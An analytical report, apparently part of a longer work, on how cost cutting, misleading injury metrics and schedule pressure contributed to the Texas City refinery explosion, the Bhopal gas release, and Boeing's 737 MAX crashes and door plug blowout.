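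Cooke predicted that the average severity of reported incidents would fall over time in an organisation with an effective learning system. This is a poor test because the average also falls when staff report more trivial events. He cites Buffalo General Hospital, where a new reporting system raised the number of reported incidents by 20% but left actual losses unchanged, so average severity would have fallen by about 17%. Total losses would be a better measure. Cooke acknowledged that there was little or no empirical evidence on whether incident-learning systems make a difference.

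### What the models can establish

System-dynamics studies of safety are now fairly common. Shire and colleagues found 63 published between 1984 and 2016, although their abstract gives the number as 40. A quarter were about healthcare and 13% about construction. Case studies made up 43%. Most of the studies (78%) included a quantitative model, and the rest used only causal diagrams.

Shire and colleagues conclude that the method can improve safety, but their review classifies the studies by sector, purpose and type of model, and does not show whether any organisation had fewer accidents after using a model. They accept that a model cannot fully predict the effects of a decision and see value in using other methods alongside it. Their short summaries may also be inaccurate. For example, they report Cooke as arguing that production pressure cannot affect commitment to safety, but it does in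 his Westray model.

Goh, Love and Lo looked more closely at eight studies of organisational accidents, including Cooke's Westray paper and *Disaster Dynamics*. Only Rudolph and Repenning clearly explained their methods. Most of the studies did not tie their models to data, although public inquiries had often produced plenty. The reviewers proposed going through an inquiry report passage by passage and keeping a link in the model, such as one from production pressure to managers' priorities, only where the text or other evidence supports it. They also recommended looking for rival explanations of the same passages.

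This would make it harder to draw a plausible diagram and then find a disaster to fit it. But hindsight would still be a problem, because inquiry reports cover organisations that have already failed.

Modellers' use of the word "test" can also mislead. Boukas and Kontogiannis (2019), in *A system dynamics approach in modeling organizational tradeoffs in safety management*, tested a model of mining by raising simulated production demands in steps and following the effect on safety over five years. This shows how the model behaves, but to find out whether mines behave the same way, researchers would have to compare the model's output with records from mines where demand rose.

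As with the Westray model, a simulation can establish that a mechanism is possible, but not that it operated in a particular company. It can also show which assumption matters most. For example, the overloaded crew recovers if the model no longer assumes that overload slows it down. Each model also makes predictions that researchers could check. If the capability trap is at work, a plant's records should show output rising after a cut in maintenance and later falling below its old level. The fall should take longer to appear where the process is more complex.

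Good records are hardest to get from the organisations that most need checking. Cooke describes a 2001 study in which Frederick Wolf compared 36 oil refineries to test normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. The more complex refineries tended to spill hazardous material more often, as the theory predicts. But some of the simpler refineries reported no spills and supplied no injury data. They may have been safer, or worse at noticing and recording what went wrong.

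## Cost cutting and misleading safety figures in chemical plants

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Many of the refinery's safety records had shown that its safeguards were failing, but its managers gave most weight to the injury rate, which was improving. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate the industry.

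### The explosion at Texas City

While restarting a unit after a month of maintenance, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The startup procedure required them to send liquid on to storage, but an operator had closed the valve. The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the gauge showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

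Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight raised the pressure until three relief valves opened. They discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases. The drum was too small, and its stack led to the open air instead of to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near office trailers, the closest 121 feet from the drum.

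### From budget targets to the control room

Amoco, the previous owner of the Texas City refinery, had been cutting costs for years before it merged with BP in 1999. Between 1992 and 1999, the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%. BP's chief executive then told the business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of one BP refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City cut 23% in the first year. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million, or 45%.

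Refinery managers, rather than executives in London, chose which safeguards to weaken as they looked for savings wherever they could find them to meet the target. In 1999 they merged two control-room jobs into one. By 2005 a single operator was running three units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal conditions. A startup takes much more attention. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had called for a second operator during startups, but on the day of the explosion there was only one. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night.

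Between 1998 and 2004 BP also halved the training department's budget, from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and cut its staff from 28 to eight. These figures include neighbouring BP plants, but Texas City received about 60% of the total. Computer lessons replaced classroom teaching. They tested facts, such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment, but did not teach operators to compare how much liquid was entering a tower with how much was leaving. From 2000 the department pressed for simulators on which operators could practise handling emergencies. It did not get them, and its head later said the reason was cost.

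The blowdown drum dated from a 1950s design, and the company passed up several chances to get rid of it:

- In 1992 OSHA cited a similar system elsewhere in the refinery as unsafe. It withdrew the citation in a 1994 settlement, after Amoco argued that the design met industry guidance.
- In 1993 Amoco considered a $400 million project that would have replaced every such stack with a flare, and rejected it because of the cost.
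- In 1997 Amoco replaced the worn-out drum with a similar one, although its own safety standard required a safer system whenever it made a major modification.
- In 2002 engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve this unit as well. A smaller pipe would save $150,000. A refinery manager chose the smaller pipe and told staff to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".

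BP disputed that the cuts had harmed safety. Its spokesman pointed out that the company's own investigation had not named budget decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*. BP also said it disagreed with parts of the federal report but did not elaborate (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

Money does not explain everything. BP put the trailers near the drum because it was convenient for the contractors, and moving them would have cost little. The team that analysed the unit's hazards never considered that the tower might overfill. Maintenance spending also rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, as expected in a capability trap. But the documents link cost directly to the missing simulators and flare, and the staffing cuts followed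 from the 1999 target.

### What managers heard and what they did

From 2002 onwards, BP's own staff, auditors and consultants repeatedly told managers that the refinery was dangerous.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study for the site's new director counted over 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and warned of a "major site incident". It recommended $235 million more for maintenance | In October BP's head of refining declared a financial "crisis mode" and told sites to curb spending. In 2003 the site proposed a $150 million programme, mostly for docks, tanks and utilities |
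| September 2003 | Auditors called the condition of the refinery poor and found safety actions overdue | The director set new goals, including a lower injury rate. In 2004 he added a 25% cut in maintenance spending |
| March 2004 | A furnace pipe ruptured and caused a $30 million fire. An inspector had recommended examining the pipe the year before | In July managers showed a visiting BP executive a "best ever" injury rate and a plan to make workers follow rules |
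| August 2004 | The site's process safety manager reported that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year | BP asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005. The site's leader won back less than half of it |
| January 2005 | Consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | The site's leader accepted the findings and said that BP executives had praised his response |
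| 15 March 2005 | The site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" | Two days later the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" |

Managers responded to most of these warnings, but usually by trying to change how workers behaved. In 2004 they expanded a programme in which staff watched one another at work and reported unsafe acts. It produced 48,000 observations that year, but these typically did not concern the process equipment or managers' decisions.

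BP's vice president for refinery safety later said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

### Why a falling injury rate gave false comfort

The standard US measure of workplace safety is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year. A company can prevent many of these with guards, harnesses and more careful habits. The explosion happened because a faulty gauge, a failed alarm, a tired operator and an undersized drum combined. Before then, none of these problems would have raised the injury rate.

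Suppose a refinery with 1,800 workers has 18 recordable injuries a year. A safety campaign halves that to nine, while neglected maintenance raises the chance of a major explosion from 1% a year to 5%. In 19 years out of 20 there would be no explosion, and the annual figures would show only the improvement.

The injury rate barely reflected deaths, let alone the risk of them. The official rate excludes deaths. BP's version included them but counted each as one injury, so the three deaths at Texas City in 2004 affected the rate no more than three minor injuries would have.

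At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP appointed an outside panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* reported the panel's central finding that BP had reduced personal injuries but had not given process safety the same emphasis. The panel said that injury data, together with a poor understanding of process safety, had given BP "a false sense of confidence" (quoted by the blog Spewing Forth, 2007). It also wrote of complacency that "People can forget to be afraid" (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007), much as Reason had written of the Chernobyl operators.

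The panel found serious deficiencies at all five refineries, but only one had suffered a disaster on this scale. Weak process safety therefore raises the risk of an accident but doesn't determine where or when one will happen. A fatal naphtha release and fire later occurred at one of the other four refineries, in Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the Board's report on the fire referred back to Texas City.

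OSHA also relied on injury figures. It concentrated its planned inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so inspectors visited places like Texas City mainly after someone had died. After the explosion, they found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine.

### Lagging and leading indicators

Lagging indicators, which count what has already gone wrong, are not all as uninformative about explosions as the injury rate. A count of leaks is also a lagging indicator, but it measures process safety. Leading indicators track the safeguards themselves, for example through the share of alarms tested on time. The Chemical Safety Board recommended using both kinds. Texas City already had most of the figures it needed:

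| Indicator | Kind | Figures at Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries | Lagging, everyday safety | "Best ever" in July 2004 |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | Lagging, process safety | 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 |
| Startups in which the tower's level rose above the gauge's range | Lagging, process safety | More than three-quarters of those in the previous five years |
| Process safety actions completed | Leading | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 (target 90%) |
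| Actions completed after process safety investigations | Leading | 33% at the end of 2004 |

Some of the rise in leaks could reflect better reporting, but the refinery's equipment was also available for use less of the time, so a real decline in its condition is more likely. The control computer stored readings of the tower's level, but nobody examined them. BP had installed a program to alert managers when a unit went outside its safe limits, but nobody had switched on the reporting feature, and the limits for this tower did not include a maximum level.

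Leading indicators are easier to falsify than a count of explosions. In 2004 auditors found that only a quarter of the unit's operators received annual appraisals, although the person responsible had recorded all the appraisals as complete. Other paperwork recorded a programme of emergency drills for the unit, but the auditors could find no evidence of it. A leading indicator is therefore useful only if somebody independent checks a sample of the work it is meant to measure.

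### Bonuses that reward silence

Half of the bonus at BP's Texas City site depended on costs and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004, the recordable injury rate was the only safety measure in the formula. BP raised the site's bonus payments despite the three deaths in 2004.

A bonus for having few injuries can discourage people from reporting them, as Cooke warned. Suppose that 50 workers will each receive $1,000 if the crew has no more than two recordable injuries in a year. Two people have already reported injuries when a third cuts his hand in December. Reporting it would cost the crew $50,000. He may well bandage the hand and keep quiet, and his supervisor, who also wants the bonus, has little reason to ask. The injury rate then looks better, although the machine that cut him is as dangerous as before. A serious burn is much harder to hide, so the reports that disappear tend to be of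 minor injuries, from which the company could have learned without anyone being badly hurt.

There were signs that incidents at Texas City were going unreported. BP's investigators of the 2004 furnace fire wrote that incentives there "may encourage hiding mistakes", and the 2005 safety plan listed unreported incidents as a major risk. But the plan attributed the failure to report to fear of the consequences, and in 2004 managers had stepped up punishment for breaking rules. These documents do not show how much the bonus contributed to under-reporting. A later section covers statistical studies of the problem.

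Bonuses can also direct attention to process safety. Until 2003, the bonus formula included the share of process safety actions completed. The site's process safety manager said that this share had fallen since BP removed it from the formula. This evidence covers only one site over two years, and staff may have completed some of the actions only on paper while they counted towards the bonus.

### Bhopal

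Texas City had a few missing or broken safeguards, but at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, almost every defence against a toxic release was out of use or inadequate on the night of 2 December 1984. Water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and set off a violent reaction. The escaping gas killed several thousand people, most of whom lived near the plant.

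The plant had been losing money. Indian farmers bought less of its pesticide than the company had forecast, the plant was running far below capacity, and Union Carbide was considering selling it. Managers had cut the crew on the methyl isocyanate unit from 12 to 6 per shift and had removed the maintenance supervisor from the night shift.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
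| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold, so that any reaction would be slow | Shut down for about six months |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Out of use, because the uncooled liquid was already warmer than the alarm's setting |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby |
| Flare | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected while a corroded pipe awaited replacement |
| Water sprays | Absorb gas in the air | Working, but unable to reach the top of the vent |

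Engineers had designed the scrubber and flare for much smaller releases, so the gas would probably have overwhelmed them even if they had been working properly. Refrigeration was the clearest loss because it would have slowed the reaction and given the crew more time. Shutting it down saved only a little electricity and coolant.

Union Carbide blamed sabotage. Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, which worked for Union Carbide, argued in 1988 that a disgruntled worker had connected a water hose directly to the tank. He cited reports of a missing pressure gauge and a nearby hose, and plant log entries that staff seemed to have altered. He also argued that water could not have reached the tank by the route most people assumed.

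Earlier in the evening, workers had been flushing pipes with water, a routine job, without first inserting a metal plate to seal off the tanks. Many former workers and Indian investigators believe that this water leaked through faulty valves into a tank. They add that Union Carbide developed the sabotage theory while defending itself against lawsuits, and that no court has found anyone guilty of sabotage.

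The dispute matters much more for deciding who let the water in than for judging the plant's safeguards. Methyl isocyanate reacts dangerously with water, so the plant needed protection against water from any source, including sabotage. Sabotage would explain how the reaction started, but not why the refrigeration was off.

### Which cuts looked dangerous at the time?

Hindsight can make almost any budget cut look reckless and almost any series of changes look like drift. The Texas City disaster cost more than $1.5 billion. Leaving aside its other benefits, the $400 million project that Amoco rejected in 1993 would have paid for itself only if it had a better than one-in-four chance of preventing a loss of that size. An executive in 1993 could have doubted that in good faith. The case for a second operator was far stronger. If the extra shift cost $1,000, it needed to prevent such a disaster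 only once in 1.5 million startups to pay for itself.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were usually well known beforehand, and that people failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Texas City largely fits this pattern. Some people at BP even knew that the injury rate was a weak measure of safety. In 2004, three BP engineers, including Texas City's own process safety manager, published an article on the lessons of a series of accidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. They wrote that counting days away from work was a poor guide to process safety.

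Still, the person cutting costs does not always know about a hazard that someone else in the company knows about. The warnings at Texas City covered the whole refinery, with its 29 oil-refining units, and the safety plan of March 2005 did not identify the unit where someone would be killed. BP's auditors had also found widespread tolerance of broken safety rules when they reviewed 35 of its businesses, most of which did not have an explosion.

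A fairer test would use only what was on paper when managers made the decision. A decision fails if someone in the company had already written that the item in question was needed to control a major hazard, and nobody had since shown otherwise. Several decisions fail this test. BP's own reviews had recommended the second operator. Amoco's standard required the company to replace the blowdown drum, which was involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, two of them with fires. At Bhopal, the operating manual called for refrigeration. Replacing classroom training with computer lessons is harder to judge, since many companies do it and nobody had set a minimum.

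BP could have applied the test in its management-of-change reviews, which it already required for changes in staffing and organisation. These reviews are the same kind of check that a plant makes before fitting a new valve. Managers did not use them for budget cuts, and the US chemical rule does not require them to. In a 2002 survey cited by the Chemical Safety Board, only 44% of chemical companies covered organisational changes in such reviews.

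The 25% target would have passed the test, because it was stated as a percentage, without mentioning any safeguard. Its dangers became clear only when somebody worked out what the refinery would have to give up to meet it, as the refinery head who refused to make the full cut seems to have done. BP could have required every site to list the affected safeguards before BP approved the savings, though nobody has measured how often such a list would stop a harmless cut.

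## Delivery schedules and weakened independent checks at Boeing

Many of the people who checked Boeing's new aircraft on the US government's behalf were Boeing employees, whose pay and careers depended on the company that had to deliver those aircraft. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

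In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how Boeing designed the software and how the FAA approved it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, in which they received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews.

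### Competition and the aim of avoiding simulator training

Airbus was selling the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, an update of a plane the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS, a flight control system, compensated by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

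An updated 737 had a commercial advantage if pilots of the older model could switch to it without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training, so it stood to lose $150 million on an order for 150 aircraft.

The training goal affected decisions about equipment. In 2013 an engineer suggested giving the MAX synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate that the aircraft can compare with its instrument readings, which Boeing's 787 already had. Managers refused because of the cost and because the change might have required simulator training. The FAA also excused the MAX from having a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. Boeing had argued that installing one was impractical and too expensive.

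Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark its milestones. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called the clock an "excitement generator" but agreed that it also reminded staff of the schedule. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, restricted stock options for keeping to that schedule. Such clocks and bonuses are common in large engineering projects and do not show that anyone neglected safety, though the history of MCAS is stronger evidence of neglect.

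### How MCAS gained authority

MCAS took its readings from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. People at Boeing pointed out most of the dangers of this design before any passenger flew on a MAX.

| Date | What Boeing staff learned or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds |
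| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training | A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan |
| 2015 | Another query from an FAA representative at Boeing: was MCAS vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor? | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| March 2016 | Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority at low speed | Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign |
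| June 2016 | Engineers asked what false sensor data would do, and whether pilots could cope with repeated activations | Colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not deal with them adequately |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing knew that the alert for a disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | It went on delivering them |

The MCAS redesign helped the aircraft meet a certification requirement on how it behaves near a stall. One activation could now move the tail by about 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected the movement. Boeing had run several of its tests only on the earlier, weaker version.

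To illustrate the value of a second sensor with invented numbers, suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading on one flight in a million, and the fleet makes 500,000 flights a year. With one sensor, MCAS would activate wrongly about once every two years. If the software switched itself off whenever two sensors disagreed, a wrong activation would require both to fail in the same way on the same flight. That would happen once in a trillion flights if the failures were independent.

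MCAS relied on a single sensor, so Boeing was depending on the pilots to respond if that sensor failed. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the tail movements or that the crew had stopped them by cutting the power. The next crew countered more than 20 activations before they lost control.

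The airlines' work was also open to criticism. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, and investigators found that the photographs he supplied as proof of the repair showed a different aircraft. But a sensor fault was foreseeable, and Boeing had left pilots largely unaware of the software that would react to it.

In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. The case has some features of knowing concealment, but many of the engineers seem to have believed that their analysis made the risk acceptable, as NASA's engineers had about the O-rings.

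### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets qualified employees of a manufacturer inspect aircraft, witness tests and approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives, and they were supposed to put the FAA's interests first when doing this work.

The House Committee documented four occasions in the MAX programme when representatives failed to do so. One was the 2013 decision to play down MCAS. Four representatives knew about the simulator test in which the pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. Not all of these omissions broke a rule.

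In November 2016, while Boeing was working to get the MAX certified, it surveyed its representatives about pressure, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of that group had perceived it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. In their comments, staff mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule and confusion from acting for the FAA while also serving as Boeing's own experts.

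These figures reflect perceptions across Boeing, not just on the MAX, and do not show how often pressure changed a decision. When members of Congress asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Knowing how to report it is of limited use, however, to someone who is afraid to do so. Muilenburg also said that competitive pressure existed every day but "never, never takes priority over safety". Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, added that the company trained managers in how to treat representatives and that the FAA had audited its response to the survey.

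The FAA's aviation safety staff had similar worries. In a draft 2020 survey, 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report safety issues, and 49% believed nobody would address safety concerns or incidents. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. Returning all certification work to the FAA would therefore not have been enough to protect that work from the pressure of Boeing's schedule.

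### The case for delegation

Manufacturers know their aircraft better than any regulator does, and they employ most of the people who could check those aircraft. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the checking itself. Even with the money, it would probably have to recruit many of those employees from the companies they would inspect.

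The history of the MAX partly supports this argument. Boeing had the in-house expertise to identify the weakness in 2015, when a company representative asked about the single sensor. The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. But no one followed up on the 2015 question by telling the FAA or making Boeing change the design.

It is also uncertain whether FAA staff applying the same rules would have rejected MCAS. A draft report from the FAA's review in early 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the regulations in developing the system and in what it told the agency. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification as a whole complied. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were defective. Elwell did concede to the committee that MCAS should have been classified as a safety-critical system, which would have brought closer scrutiny.

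If the rules were at fault, making the checkers independent would not have solved the problem on its own. Checkers also need the right to see results such as the 2012 simulator test, and a rule strict enough to justify refusing approval.

### Unfinished aircraft at Renton

Production pressure also affected the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, wrote to the head of the 737 programme, Scott Campbell, that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He described tired employees and pressure to keep to the schedule, and said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met in July, Pierson said the military would have halted production over such problems. By his account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

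Half-finished aircraft were piling up at the plant. According to press reports cited by the committee, managers told staff that pausing production was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price. Boeing reached a rate of 52 aircraft a month. At that rate, even a one-week pause would have delayed about 12 aircraft.

Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had examined Pierson's concerns and added some quality checks, but had not changed the production rate. The company cut the rate to 42 a month only after the second crash. It suspended production in January 2020, with about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage, and restarted in May.

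The committee found no evidence that the problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash. Those problems are more relevant as background to an accident in January 2024, which began with a mistake in the same factory.

### The door plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 at 14,830 feet, about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

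Four bolts should have held the plug in place. In September 2023, workers at Renton opened it so that contractors could repair damaged rivets nearby, and nobody put the bolts back. The repair was out of sequence, meaning that the aircraft had moved along the assembly line before the work was done. Such work is risky because it can disturb parts that others have already installed and inspected.

Boeing required anyone who removed a part to create a record, which would lead to an inspection once the part was back in place. When workers opened the door plug, nobody created a record, so nobody inspected the bolts. The aircraft's other paperwork could look complete without it. After 17 months, investigators still could not identify who had left the bolts out, Good Morning America reported.

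*Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, the NTSB's summary of its investigation, places most of the responsibility on the company rather than individual mechanics. The Board also found that the FAA had failed to deal effectively with known faults in Boeing's recordkeeping and parts handling, according to the trade outlet Airport Industry-News. The Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and the FAA", the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* reported.

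Boeing's safety management system was voluntary at the time. The NTSB concluded that for the two years before the accident, the system was inadequate, lacked formal FAA oversight and did not identify risks in advance. A properly working system could have detected repeated failures to record removed parts and treated them as a hazard.

The Board named training, guidance and oversight in its statement of the cause, but not the delivery schedule. Pressure to keep the production line moving could explain why workers repaired the rivets out of sequence. It explains the missing record less well, because a poorly trained crew might have failed to make the record even on a slower line.

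### A system that few employees understood

After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety management, and the FAA convened a panel of experts in March 2023. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, considered seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* appeared in February 2024, seven weeks after the door plug accident, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

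The panel found that Boeing's written procedures matched the ICAO and FAA frameworks, and the FAA had already accepted Boeing's safety management system. Yet many employees could not show that they knew the system's purpose or how it worked. The documents were complex and kept changing. Between 2022 and 2023 Boeing revised its main safety manual and described the changes only as "Major Rewrite". It counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

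Internal reporting had similar weaknesses. Boeing preferred employees to raise concerns through a system called Speak Up, but most preferred to tell their managers, and some doubted that the system was really anonymous. The panel could not verify that anyone recorded the concerns raised with managers and resolved them systematically. Managers could also end up investigating complaints from within their own chain of command.

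Boeing had reorganised the unit that did delegated work for the FAA, to separate it from the engineers whose designs it approved. The panel judged that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still influence pay and the order in which staff would be furloughed. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to their old ones.

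The panel also found that Boeing had detailed procedures for assessing the safety of product decisions, but none for identifying which business decisions could affect safety. BP's refinery managers had similarly cut budgets without a management-of-change review. A decision to raise output or cut experienced staff could therefore be made without a safety review.

Product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonuses for 2022, or roughly $43,000 of a $1 million bonus. Executives also had to complete safety management training to qualify under the long-term incentive scheme, but finishing a course shows little about the decisions a person makes afterwards.

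In January 2023 the FAA proposed that manufacturers adopt a code of ethics making clear that safety was their highest priority. That August, Boeing replaced "we make safety our top priority" in its safety policy with "safety is our foundation". The panel did not say that the new wording had made any difference on the factory floor, and it thought the FAA might find it hard to regulate how companies act on such phrases.

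The report is limited because the panel relied mainly on interviews and did not measure safety at Boeing over time. The panel also praised some of Boeing's efforts, including better training each year and a programme in which employees taught safety management to colleagues in their own groups.

### Shareholders, values and structure

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, attributes the crashes to a shift in the late twentieth century, when Boeing began to put returns to shareholders ahead of engineering and passenger safety. His 2025 book, *Boeing, the 737 MAX Crisis and Aviation Safety*, also covers the incentives that followed from this shift and the dangers of adding a safety device to an aircraft when a different design might have removed the hazard.

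This helps explain why the pressure lasted through several changes of management, but it explains less well why the disasters happened at Boeing. *Boeing's failures illustrate fundamental flaws in modern business values* (SafetyAtWorkBlog, 2025), a review of the book, suggests that the same management ideas are probably present in most companies founded in the last 40 years. If so, the ideas alone do not distinguish Boeing from companies that have had no comparable accident. The single sensor, the training promise and the delegation arrangements are more specific causes.

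Hopkins also doubts that Boeing has chosen the right remedy. Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in 2024, introduced five new company values in 2025 and told staff, "Changing our culture starts with each of us." Hopkins (2025) replied in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* that executives cannot reliably change adults' values by asking them to change, but can change how the organisation works. He wants quality inspectors to report to a senior executive instead of local business managers. A later section examines this kind of independent authority.

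His argument fits the panel's evidence that employees had heard a lot about safety but still feared retaliation. But Boeing had already tried a structural change, moving the delegated unit away from the business, and some staff kept working under their old supervisors. A new reporting line also has to change who sets people's pay and assesses their work in practice.

### Changes after the door plug accident

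In January 2024 the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month, a limit that did not depend on Boeing's managers resisting commercial pressure. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing resume issuing the final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, work that FAA inspectors had taken over after earlier failures. In October, after reviewing the production lines, it raised the limit to 42 a month.

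In April 2024, the FAA also issued a final rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems, giving existing companies about three years to comply. Boeing's system had previously been voluntary, with no formal oversight. However, the expert panel had questioned whether the FAA had the capacity to oversee such systems effectively. Both the agency and Boeing were losing experienced staff.

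The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking the completion of each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). After the NTSB's hearing in June 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed Boeing and the previous administration for taking "their eye off the ball", CBS News reported. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but had more to do, according to OPB (2025).

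None of this measures how much safer Boeing's work has become. A higher production limit reflects the FAA's judgement of the factory, and a completed recommendation may have produced only a new document. When the panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its efforts to protect delegated staff were working, the company supplied none.

Two fairly inexpensive measurements would provide better evidence. Auditors could pick finished aircraft at random and check how many of the parts workers removed during assembly had a removal record. Boeing could also repeat the 2016 survey of its delegated staff, preferably through an outside body they trust, and see whether fewer than 39% now report undue pressure.

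## Statistical evidence on production pressure and accidents

Investigators examined Westray, Texas City and Boeing because people had died. They found heavy pressure to produce in each case, but nobody held a comparable inquiry at the mines, refineries and factories that worked under similar pressure without a disaster. Investigators can trace how pressure affected particular decisions, but measuring how much it raised the risk requires a comparison with sites that had no disaster.

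If 900 of 1,000 plants were under heavy production pressure, and every plant had a 1% chance of a disaster regardless of that pressure, about ten plants would have disasters, nine of them under heavy pressure. Inquiries would then attribute 90% of the disasters to production pressure, although it had caused none of them. Someone would have to study the other 990 plants to discover the mistake.

### What a causal test needs

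Firms under heavy pressure differ from firms under light pressure in other ways too, so comparing them cannot by itself isolate the effect of pressure. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, describe the ideal experiment for one kind of pressure, a shortage of money. A researcher would take two identical firms, give extra money to one chosen at random, and see whether its injury rate fell relative to the other's.

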